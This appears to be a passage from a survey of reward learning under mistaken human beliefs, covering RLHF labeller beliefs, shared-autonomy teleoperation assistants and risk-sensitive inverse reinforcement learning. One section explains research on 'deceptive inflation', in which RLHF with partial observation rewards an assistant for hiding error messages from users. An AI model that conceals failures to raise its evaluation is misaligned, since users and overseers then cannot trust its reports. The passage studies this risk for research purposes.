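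This bias produced a visibly poor fit that could alert an analyst, whereas the wrong reward perfectly reproduced the behavior of the walker with the false belief about the park gate. However, Banerjee and colleagues picked the scene to show that such failures are possible, and a more flexible reward function might have fitted better.

A larger test used ten traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while the simulated driver paid attention to only one of them at a time. The algorithm recovered the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. Every test gave the algorithm the reward, and none used data on real drivers' attention, so the results don't show how well it would separate habits from goals in practice.

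### False beliefs in comparisons between behaviours

When people compare two behaviours, as they do in RLHF, their answers depend partly on what they think each behaviour will lead to. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. No participant saw the elf walk, so none could find out which was true.

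Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to new positions, and placing obstacles to interrupt a plan. The instructions changed how likely they thought the elf was to slip, and this changed all three kinds of feedback, although the goal was the same for everyone. The trial shows that beliefs affect feedback, but since the researchers supplied the beliefs, it can't show how often people hold false ones. Another limitation is that nearly all the participants were from one university.

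People's beliefs about the AI system matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the short road, but a car that drives poorly could fall off the cliff if trained on that preference.

In their grid experiment, simulated labellers compared routes for a system that sometimes moved at random. The table shows the average reward after training.

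| Random moves that labellers assumed | System with no random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs among labellers gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the system that made 10 per cent of its moves at random, which did better when labellers thought it made no random moves.

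Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a simulated car driving either well or badly, and asked them to compare other clips, all showing legal driving. People who had seen bad driving preferred more cautious clips than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and used only answers given with very high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of what the system currently does, including its failures.

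In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to separate goals from beliefs without correcting the beliefs. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot takes a single step to the left edge of a grid, and in another it takes two steps towards the treasure. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

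What the learner infers depends on how it assumes people score clips:

| Score | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | People consider only what the clip shows |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)] | People compare each action with the best available one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | People add the reward they expect after the clip ends |

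Q* and V* are the values of actions and states under the best possible behaviour. A learner that uses cumulative advantage, and correctly models the robot as unable to leave the grid, would infer a large reward on the left. A learner that uses bootstrapped return estimates r and V separately, and V doesn't have to be correct. This learner can give the left-hand edge a high V, meaning that the person expects good things to follow, without giving it any reward.

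The comparisons can separate r from V because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only where the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together explain all of a person's comparisons, then r correctly represents the person's goals. Their proof assumes that some reward function can represent those goals, and that people judge a clip by what they imagine happening next. It also assumes that the clip has no permanent effect on the future they imagine.

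In one simulation, two people had the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through the walls and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 cells. It needed fewer comparisons when every clip ended in the same place, because V then cancels out.

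The bootstrapped model also works if people use partial return, since it can set V to zero everywhere. It can fail if they use cumulative advantage with false beliefs about the dynamics. But if there is no discounting and the person knows exactly where each action in the clip leads, the advantages add up to the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting point. The bootstrapped and cumulative advantage models then predict the same choices between clips that start in the same place, even if the person is wrong about what happens after the clips end.

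### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Marklund and Van Roy assume that people see everything in a clip, but evaluators of AI systems often see only a log or a final answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees observations, o, and uses them to guess what really happened, s. If B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to each possibility and G(s) is its true total reward, then the evaluator scores what they see as

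Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

Standard RLHF treats this score as the true reward, so it trains the system to produce behaviour that looks good to the evaluator.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, not trying 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, since the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, and so scores the log at −0.6.

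An assistant that shows its errors earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average. One that hides them actually earns 0, but the evaluator gives it 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, so training would favour hiding errors. This incentive would disappear only if the evaluator believed that more than 83 per cent of empty logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a system that scores better by making evaluators overestimate it more. Evaluators who are too suspicious can cause a different problem, called "overjustification". If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious evaluator may assume that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if each situation always produces the same observations and standard RLHF prefers a suboptimal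 policy, that policy must show at least one of the two problems when compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF rejects.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but some rewards may still be impossible to identify. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the evaluator's choices. An evaluator who thinks the cases are equally likely would make the same choices if both were worth 6, or if success with suppressed errors were worth 12 and success without suppression were worth 0. A learner that settled on the second set of values would still encourage the assistant to suppress errors.

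Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices left the reward ambiguous. The reward was also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck. They prove that when there is no such ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

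An evaluator's beliefs are much harder to specify outside such small examples, because nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing beliefs by the features that people think a behaviour has, and how strongly it has them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't have a full list of those features. They also suggest ways to avoid modelling beliefs, such as paying for complete observations of some behaviours and combining the resulting judgements with cheaper ones based on partial information.

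## Helping an operator who misjudges the machine

An estimate of someone's false beliefs can also help them while they are still acting. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot or vehicle from a distance, often with a joystick and a camera view. According to a review of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, quoted in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022), operator errors were the biggest threat to the robots' performance.

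In shared autonomy, the operator and an automated assistant control the machine together. The assistant usually doesn't know where the operator wants to go, so it infers this from their commands. This inference is a small, fast version of IRL that chooses from a short list of possible goals instead of estimating a full reward function. If the assistant treats the operator's consistent misjudgement of the machine as noise, it can steer toward the wrong destination.

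### How a misjudged command points to the wrong goal

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, built an assistant for people who use a joystick to guide a robot's fork to a bite of food. The assistant calculates how efficiently the latest command leads to each bite, then uses Bayes' rule and a noisy-rational model of the operator to update the probability that each bite is the goal. An older kind of assistant waited to help until it was confident about one goal, which took 29.4 seconds on average. The newer one starts moving towards all the likely bites at once.

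Javdani and colleagues' assistant updates its estimate of the operator's goal only from the operator's commands. If it also used its own movements, it would count each one it made towards a likely goal, such as moving the fork, as more evidence for that goal. But it interprets the commands using the machine's real dynamics, as if the operator knew them.

Suppose a craft is at position 0 on a line, with landing pads at 2 and 4. The operator can order no thrusts, one or two. They believe that each thrust moves the craft one unit, but it really moves two. They want the pad at 2, so they order two thrusts. If a command's value is minus the distance left to the goal, and β = 1, the probabilities of this order are:

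| Dynamics that the assistant assumes the operator has in mind | If the goal is the pad at 2 | If the goal is the pad at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real: two units per thrust | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Internal: one unit per thrust | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If both pads start out equally likely, an assistant that uses the real dynamics gives the wrong pad a probability of 89 per cent. After three flights to the same pad that started this way, the odds in favour of the wrong pad would reach about 540 to one.

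An assistant given the operator's beliefs can't infer which pad they want, because an operator with those beliefs would begin a flight to either pad by ordering two thrusts. But it can work out where the operator expects the craft to be after the command, which is enough to help.

### Internal-to-real dynamics transfer

Reddy and colleagues built their 2018 method, internal-to-real dynamics transfer, on this idea. The assistant first reads the command through the operator's internal dynamics, which it has estimated from tasks with known goals. This gives a probability for each state that the operator might expect next. The assistant then predicts what each available action would really do, and executes the one whose outcome is closest to the operator's expectation:

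a = argminₐ′ D_KL( T_int(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a′) )

Here a_h is the operator's command, T_int is the internal dynamics and T_real is the real dynamics. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s′) · ln[P(s′) / Q(s′)]

It is zero when the real action would do exactly what the operator expects, and large when the expected outcome would be very unlikely.

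If both predictions were exact, the divergence would be infinite for every action that missed the expected position, however narrowly. The craft example therefore needs some uncertainty. If both predictions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres:

| Operator's order | Expected position | Fire no thrusts | Fire one thrust | Fire two thrusts |
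|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thrust | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Two thrusts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The assistant doesn't have to work out which pad the operator wants. When the operator orders two thrusts, the assistant fires one, and the craft arrives at 2, as the operator expected. The operator can stop if they want the pad there, or order two more thrusts to reach the other pad, in which case the assistant again fires one.

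When the operator orders a single thrust, the assistant can't move the craft one unit as the operator expects, because no real action does that. Transfer works well only if the machine can at least roughly reproduce the steps the operator has in mind.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated operator who steered a dot towards a target and ignored inertia, as people often do when they judge how objects move. The operator believed each key press set the dot's velocity, when in fact it added to the existing velocity. Without help, the dot swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The algorithm recovered the false belief from 1,000 attempts at each of 49 tasks, and with assistance the dot tended to move directly to the target.

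### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues also tested transfer on the 12 people who played Lunar Lander. The players used a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags, which could be at any of nine sites. After some practice, each person played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, determine the game's physics. The algorithm drew 100 random settings of these numbers and estimated which settings best explained the players' commands. Game speed made much more difference than the other six, so the researchers varied it alone. The best-fitting speed was lower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, so this result matches the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity.

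Some people played with assistance before they had played any unassisted games to learn from, so the assistant used a model fitted to the earlier participants. The researchers later fitted a model to each player's own games and found that it matched the one the assistant had used.

With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Reddy and colleagues plot these rates for each player and do not report averages, but both differences were highly significant, with F statistics of 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, against a threshold of 4.8 at the usual 5 per cent level. Players also performed 84 actions per minute with assistance and 18 without, and the faster rate helped them keep the craft steady.

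The players rated their agreement with several statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

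The change in the first rating was not statistically significant, while the second nearly doubled. We would expect this if the assistant often replaced the player's command with one that did what the player had meant. Players still seem to have crashed fairly often, since even with assistance the average answer for the last rating was on the "disagree" side of the scale.

### Whether better landings confirm the beliefs

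Nobody knows what the players believed about the physics, so the researchers couldn't check the estimate directly. They argue that the success of the assistance gives some confidence in the estimate. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. A slower, steadier craft may be easier for anyone to land, including someone who understands gravity perfectly but can't react in time.

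A reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues raised a similar point about the grid experiment with mixed-up buttons. The reviewer asked whether a user who knew what the buttons did might still press the wrong ones under time pressure.

Assistants with no model of the operator's beliefs have also helped people play this game. Reddy describes a "copilot" that learned by trial and error how to adjust a pilot's commands. Pilots with the copilot also switched between actions faster and flew more steadily than pilots flying alone. The assistant in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), which is meant to keep the pilot out of states that are bad whatever the goal, improved people's control of the lander. Faster switching and steadier flight are therefore weak evidence that an assistant has identified a particular false belief.

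A fairer test would compare transfer with an assistant that slowed the craft by the same amount but ignored the player's beliefs. Researchers could also pause the game and ask players where the craft would be a second later. Players with a false belief about gravity would still predict wrongly, while those who were only slow to react would not.

The distinction matters for reward inference because slow reactions and a false belief about gravity would lead to different behavior in new tasks. If players are only slow to react, a learner that attributes their errors to a false belief about gravity will misinterpret their actions whenever they have time to think. Another reviewer suggested a task with a different objective, such as hovering. If a learner used beliefs estimated from landings to infer correctly that a player was trying to hover, that would be better evidence for those beliefs than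 a higher landing rate.

### Changing what the operator sees

Operators can also be wrong about what the machine is doing now. Reddy separates these perception errors from planning errors, where the operator misjudges what a command will do next.

Delayed feedback can make an operator misjudge the state of a device. If a device moves at 10 centimetres per second and the picture is 0.2 seconds late, the device is 2 centimetres ahead of where it appears to be. Golub, Chase and Yu dealt with this problem in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (2013). According to the first reviewer's summary, they studied rhesus monkeys using a brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a device. Because of the delay, a monkey had to act on its own estimate of the device's current state. A command that looked wrong for the real state could therefore be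 right for the state the monkey had estimated.

Their method estimates the monkey's internal dynamics from its commands, but it works only when the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus Gaussian noise, and the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error. Reddy and colleagues' 2018 method removes these restrictions but doesn't model delayed feedback.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, leave the operator's commands alone and change the picture. The assistant estimates the true state, predicts what the operator would believe after seeing each possible image, and shows the image that brings the operator's belief closest to its own:

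õ = argmin_o D_KL( b(s) ‖ b_H(s | o) )

Here b is the assistant's belief about the current state, and b_H is its prediction of the operator's belief after seeing image o. As with transfer, the assistant can help without being given the operator's goal, but its training requires known goals, so after each attempt people report what they were trying to do.

Twelve people tried the method on several tasks. In a driving game, the picture froze half of the time, and people steered as if the frozen image were current. When the assistant filled the gaps with generated images of where the car probably was, people drove much better (p < 0.001). Here the researchers told the assistant what the bias was.

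In a navigation task, the assistant had to learn the bias. People used a map and messages about nearby objects to work out where they were on a grid, but the researchers had left some objects off the map. The algorithm correctly inferred that people ignored messages about the missing objects. This is stronger evidence than the landing study, because the researchers had created the bias and could check the algorithm's inference. However, the model had only one unknown number, and the algorithm had to combine data from several people to estimate it.

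The third task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players used only the side thrusters and tried to keep the craft level. The algorithm inferred that players underestimated the craft's tilt, so the assistant exaggerated the tilt shown on the indicator. For example, if a player perceived every angle as half its true size, the indicator would have to show 20 degrees for a tilt of 10.

The craft stayed more level with the exaggerated indicator (p < 0.05). Everyone played without assistance first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. However, Reddy and colleagues report that performance was fairly constant until the assistance began and then improved sharply. The exaggerated indicator may also have helped because larger movements are easier to notice, whether or not the player underestimates tilt.

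Researchers have used two different explanations of people's errors to improve their play in versions of the same game. One is that players misjudge the physics, and the other is that they misperceive the tilt. Both may be partly right, but better play alone can't show which bias a player has.

### Operators who learn with practice

The 2018 method assumes that an operator's beliefs stay fixed, so it can go wrong when the operator learns. Suppose the operator in the craft example learns that each thrust moves the craft two units. To reach the pad at 4, they now correctly order two thrusts. An assistant that still uses the old model of their beliefs infers that they expect to arrive at 2, so it fires one thrust and leaves them at the wrong pad.

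Assistance could also stop operators from learning. As long as the assistant makes the craft do what they expect, they have no reason to revise a false belief about how it moves, and they may be badly prepared if the assistant fails. Players in the landing study agreed more strongly that they had improved over time when they had assistance (5.83) than when they didn't (3.08). These ratings don't show whether they had learned the real physics or had got used to the different behavior of the assisted craft.

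The assistant in *Assisted Perception* can update its model after each attempt, but it fits one fixed model to all the attempts so far, so old mistakes continue to influence the model after the person has stopped making them. Giving more weight to recent attempts would help the assistant keep up with the person, but would leave it with less data. Reddy and colleagues say that in practice, people adapt to the assistant in ways that tend to improve performance.

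An operator may also change their goal in response to the assistant, for example by accepting a different landing pad once the craft is heading there. Their later commands would then give little evidence of their original goal. Javdani and colleagues describe a method that estimates how willing each person is to change goals, but say it requires too much computation for continuous movement.

### Using gaze as a second source of evidence

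A more recent system gets around part of the problem by also watching the operator's eyes. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, worked at Amazon on a robot arm that picks items out of a container. Their assistant updates the probability of each possible goal, g, from the direction of the joystick command, M, and the point on the screen where the operator is looking, Z:

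bₜ(g) ∝ P(M | g) · P(Z | g) · bₜ₋₁(g)

Both likelihoods are bell curves. The full system also smooths the updates so that a single noisy reading has less effect.

The assistant takes more control as it becomes more certain of the goal. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the goal probabilities, scaled so that 1 means all the goals are equally likely and 0 means it is certain of one. This number determines how closely the robot follows the joystick, and 1 minus this number determines how strongly it moves towards the likely goals.

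Twenty people used an Xbox controller to pick up items in a set order. With the assistant, they took an average of 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier methods that adjust assistance by distance. They also used at least 60 per cent less joystick input. The assistant took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90 per cent confidence in a goal. People rated their sense of control about as highly as with the better of the two earlier methods. That method knew the target in advance but left them in full control until the arm was close to it.

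Genua and colleagues don't model what the operator believes about the robot. If the operator consistently misjudged how the joystick moved the arm, the assistant would treat the error as random. It could then become confident about the wrong item and take more control. In the craft example, a belief of 89 per cent in the wrong pad gives a scaled entropy of 0.5, so this rule would give the assistant half the control after one misjudged command.

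Gaze can counteract such an error, because people can look at the right object even if they misunderstand the controls. The misjudged command favoured the wrong pad by about 8 to 1. If the operator looks at the right pad, and such a look is ten times as likely when that pad is their goal, the combined odds favour the right pad by about 1.2 to 1. This works only if errors in gaze and commands are independent, as the model assumes. When an operator watches the arm drift towards the wrong object, both their gaze and their commands may be misleading.

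The participants practised until they felt comfortable with the controls, so the experiment did not test how the system copes with people who misjudge the robot. Genua and colleagues have also not yet compared the full system with a version that uses only motion, which would show how much the gaze data contributed.

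## Correcting for attitudes to risk

Someone can know exactly how a machine works and what the odds are, and still choose differently from a person who cares only about averages. Suppose a driver is behind a car that brakes hard one time in ten. If the driver is following closely when it brakes hard, the cars collide, which counts as a loss of 10. Hanging back avoids any collision but always loses 2 in time. Following closely loses only 1 on average, but this driver judges each option by the average of its worst 20 per cent of outcomes. For following closely, half of those outcomes are collisions and half are uneventful, so the average loss is 5. This is more than the loss of 2 from hanging back, so the driver hangs back.

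The noisy-rational model assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning they compare options by their average outcomes. If we ignore noise, the driver's choice fits this assumption only if a tenth of the cost of a collision is at least 2. A learner estimating that cost would therefore infer 20 or more, at least twice the real cost.

Now suppose the driver has to choose between a 30 per cent chance of the same collision and a sure cost of 8. The learner, which puts the cost of a collision at 20, calculates that the risk costs 6 on average and predicts that the driver will take it. But the driver's worst 20 per cent of outcomes are all collisions, so the driver treats the risk as a cost of 10 and chooses the sure cost of 8.

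A higher estimate would correct this prediction but spoil others, because no single collision cost fits everything this driver does:

| Chance of a collision | Most the driver would pay to avoid it | Collision cost a risk-neutral learner would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 |
| 20% | 10 | 50 |
| 30% | 10 | 33 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

A learner that estimated 50 would predict that the driver would pay up to 25 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing 10.

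### From utility curves to risk measures

Economists traditionally model caution with expected utility. The person puts each outcome through a curve, u, and averages the results:

EU = Σᵢ pᵢ · u(zᵢ)

For example, if a cost of z feels as bad as z², following closely scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and hanging back scores 4, so the person hangs back. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) want a broader model because experiments have repeatedly found that people break the rules of expected utility, and because the theory doesn't distinguish between odds that people know and odds that they don't. They also cite a theorem that a curve that implies slight caution about moderate costs also implies extreme caution about large ones.

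The driver in the example also breaks the rules of expected utility, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 seems as bad to this driver as losing 10 for certain. If u(0) is zero, they would require u(10) = 0.2 × u(10), which is true only if losing 10 doesn't matter to the driver.

A risk measure, ρ, is any rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, assumed that people use a coherent risk measure, which has to obey four axioms:

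- If one plan costs no more than another whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two gambles together is never more than the sum of their separate risks, so spreading bets can't hurt.

The driver's rule is a coherent risk measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α, it is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. A formula that also works when only a few outcomes are possible is

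CVaR_α(Z) = minᵣ { r + (1/α) · E[max(Z − r, 0)] }

When α = 0.2, the minimum for following closely is at r = 0 and equals 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. When α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, its value approaches the worst possible outcome.

The algorithms below depend on a theorem from mathematical finance. It proves that every coherent risk measure is the worst average cost over some set, P, of probability distributions:

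ρ(Z) = max_{q ∈ P} E_q[Z]

Singh and colleagues call P the risk envelope. A person whose envelope contains only the true distribution is risk-neutral, while one whose envelope contains every distribution considers only the worst case. For CVaR at 20 per cent, the envelope contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as it really is. The driver can therefore treat the chance of hard braking as anything up to 0.5, and the worst average cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

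The same theorem can explain why people dislike unknown odds. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black pays $10. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices, since red and black can't both make up less than half of it. But suppose a person's envelope for the second urn allows any share of red from 40 to 60 per cent. Whichever colour pays, the worst case for the second urn is a 40 per cent chance of winning, worth $4, while a draw from the first urn is worth $5.

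Ellsberg's trick of reversing the stakes also helps distinguish caution from a false belief. In choosing how closely to follow, the cautious driver acts just like a risk-neutral person who wrongly believes that the car ahead brakes hard half the time. If both were offered a bet that paid 10 whenever the car braked hard, the person with the false belief would value it at 5, while the cautious driver would value it at nothing because the worst 20 per cent of its outcomes all pay nothing.

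### Narrowing down the envelope

When the learner is given the person's loss for each outcome, it can work out the envelope by elimination. Suppose a driver chooses a gap of u car lengths, with a loss of (4 − u)² if the car ahead brakes and u² if it doesn't. If the driver thinks the chance of braking is q, the best gap is 4q.

A gap of 1 is the best choice when q = 0.25, and its average cost is then 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. If the driver's envelope included a higher chance of braking, the worst-case cost of this gap would be above 3, and the driver would have left a larger one. So if the driver chooses a gap of 1, the learner can discard every distribution with q above 0.25.

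Singh and colleagues' algorithm starts with all possible distributions and goes through the recorded choices one at a time. For each choice, it looks at the distributions under which the chosen action would have been best and finds the action's highest average cost under any of them. It then discards every distribution under which the action's average cost is higher than that. Each step is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In a simulated system with three possible outcomes, about 20 choices brought the estimated envelope close to the true one.

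The learner cannot infer the lowest chance of braking in the driver's envelope from the gap of 1. To do that, it would need a situation in which braking is the better outcome for the driver. Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and suitably curved costs, the remaining set predicts every choice correctly, though it may still be larger than the true envelope. The proof also assumes that the driver chooses perfectly. If a driver carelessly left a gap of 0.4, the algorithm would permanently discard every chance of braking above 10 per cent.

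If the costs are unknown too, the learner has to estimate products of probabilities and cost weights. A collision with a chance of 0.5 and a cost of 10 adds as much to the average cost as one with a chance of 0.1 and a cost of 50. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a separate unknown, which keeps the problem a linear programme. Since the probabilities and the weights must each add up to one, adding up the products then recovers both. If the estimates of the weights disagree widely, the learner hasn't separated costs from probabilities. In a simulation with three kinds of cost and 200 choices, the estimates clustered near the true weights.

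Real driving is a series of decisions, which makes elimination harder. Majumdar and colleagues assumed that a driver prepares for the other car's next manoeuvre and then reacts to it. Their algorithm had to infer how the driver would have reacted to manoeuvres that the other car never made. This becomes unmanageable when the driver plans for two manoeuvres in a row, so Singh and colleagues switched to maximum likelihood, which looks for the costs and envelope that make the recorded driving most probable:

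P(plan) ∝ exp(−β · τ(plan))

Here τ is the risk-adjusted cost of the plan, including what may follow it. This is the softmax rule with a risk measure in place of an average, so it allows for careless choices. It lacks the guarantees of the elimination method, but it makes the envelope simpler. With four possible manoeuvres, the envelope is a lowest and a highest probability for each.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

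Singh and colleagues tested this method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes. The first three each had a probability of 0.3, and changing lanes had a probability of 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities, and had to stay as close behind the car as they could without colliding. After a minute of practice, each person drove for about a minute to train the model and about another to test it.

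The risk-sensitive method had smaller prediction errors than a risk-neutral learner that used the true probabilities and the same softmax rule. The table shows by how much.

| Prediction | Average reduction in error | Range across the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 10.6% | 2.6% to 22.0% |
| Speed relative to the car ahead | 11.4% | −0.3% to 23.1% |
| Sideways position | 11.0% | −2.7% to 22.2% |
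| Sideways speed | 9.8% | −3.0% to 22.9% |

The risk-sensitive model improved predicted distance most for the most cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back. When this driver came closer than usual, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model favoured moving closer still. The risk-neutral model did better in a few moments when the cars were far apart and there was little danger. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and seemed risk-neutral, the two models predicted distance about equally well.

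Caution may not account for all of the improvement. Singh and colleagues point out that most of the danger came from the other car speeding up or slowing down, yet in percentage terms the sideways predictions improved about as much as the others. Even for the driver who seemed risk-neutral, the two sideways measures improved by 12 and 14 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the flexibility of the risk-sensitive model, which has eight extra numbers to fit to each person.

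False beliefs are another possible explanation. For the most cautious driver, the inferred chance of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, but the true figure was 0.3. Someone who dislikes risk but knows the odds should have 0.3 in their envelope. Its absence suggests that the driver overestimated how often the other car braked, although Singh and colleagues think the model also overfitted slightly. A fairer comparison would include a risk-neutral learner that fits one set of believed probabilities to each driver. If it predicted the driving equally well, there would be no need to assume any dislike of risk.

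The study also can't show which method inferred people's goals more accurately, because nobody knows how much each person minded falling behind or getting too close. The two methods did infer different weights, as the table shows for the most cautious driver and for another whose behaviour suggested a strong dislike of unknown odds.

| Cost | Cautious driver, risk-sensitive | Cautious driver, risk-neutral | Other driver, risk-sensitive | Other driver, risk-neutral |
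|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Falling behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the second driver, the risk-neutral learner gave getting too close more than twice the weight, as in the example at the start of this section. For the cautious driver, it gave it about half the weight, the opposite of what the example suggests. Singh and colleagues emphasise how similar this driver's weights are overall. They argue that adjusting the costs can't substitute for modelling risk, since the predictions were so different.

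### Other models of caution

Other papers model caution differently. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) assumes that people react unevenly to good and bad surprises. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) again uses utility curves but applies them to the total reward. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) keeps coherent risk measures and lets the learner choose the questions.

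| Method | What the learner must know beforehand | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, elimination | The possible outcomes, and either the cost of each or the features it depends on | With known costs, enough of the envelope to predict choices |
| Singh and colleagues, maximum likelihood | The possible outcomes and the features that costs depend on | Estimates of the costs and the envelope, with no guarantee |
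| Ratliff and Mazumdar | The rewards, the dynamics and the general shape of the reaction to surprises | Numbers that set the exact shape |
| Lazzati and Metelli | The rewards | A range of utility curves from one environment, or the exact curve from every possible environment |
| Cheng and colleagues | A finite list of candidates that includes the right one | The costs, the risk measure and the discount factor |

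Ratliff and Mazumdar start from Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns the value of each action by trial and error. After each step, the agent compares what happened with what it expected and moves its estimate in the direction of the surprise, y. In their version, a function v distorts the surprise first:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [v(y) − v₀]

Here α is the learning rate and v₀ is a fixed baseline, which is zero in their experiments. In one simple case, v multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. With κ = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size, and the estimate for following closely settles at −2.5, where the two kinds balance:

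0.9 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.1 × 1.5 × 7.5

This driver also hangs back, since −2 is better than −2.5. But they would value a 30 per cent chance of a collision at −5.6, so they would take that risk to avoid a certain loss of 8, whereas the driver who uses CVaR would not. A learner that correctly treats someone as cautious can still make the wrong prediction if it has the wrong model of their caution.

To infer v, the algorithm adjusts its parameters in small steps until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. Ratliff and Mazumdar tested it only on simulated people. They generated 10,000 routes through a grid from a simulated person whose v had the S-shape that psychologists use to describe reactions to gains and losses. The average gap between the true and predicted choice probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 when the algorithm assumed the right type of curve and 0.054 when it assumed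 an exponential one. Both versions correctly predicted the person's most likely route, so a correct prediction of the route is weak evidence that the algorithm assumed the right type of curve.

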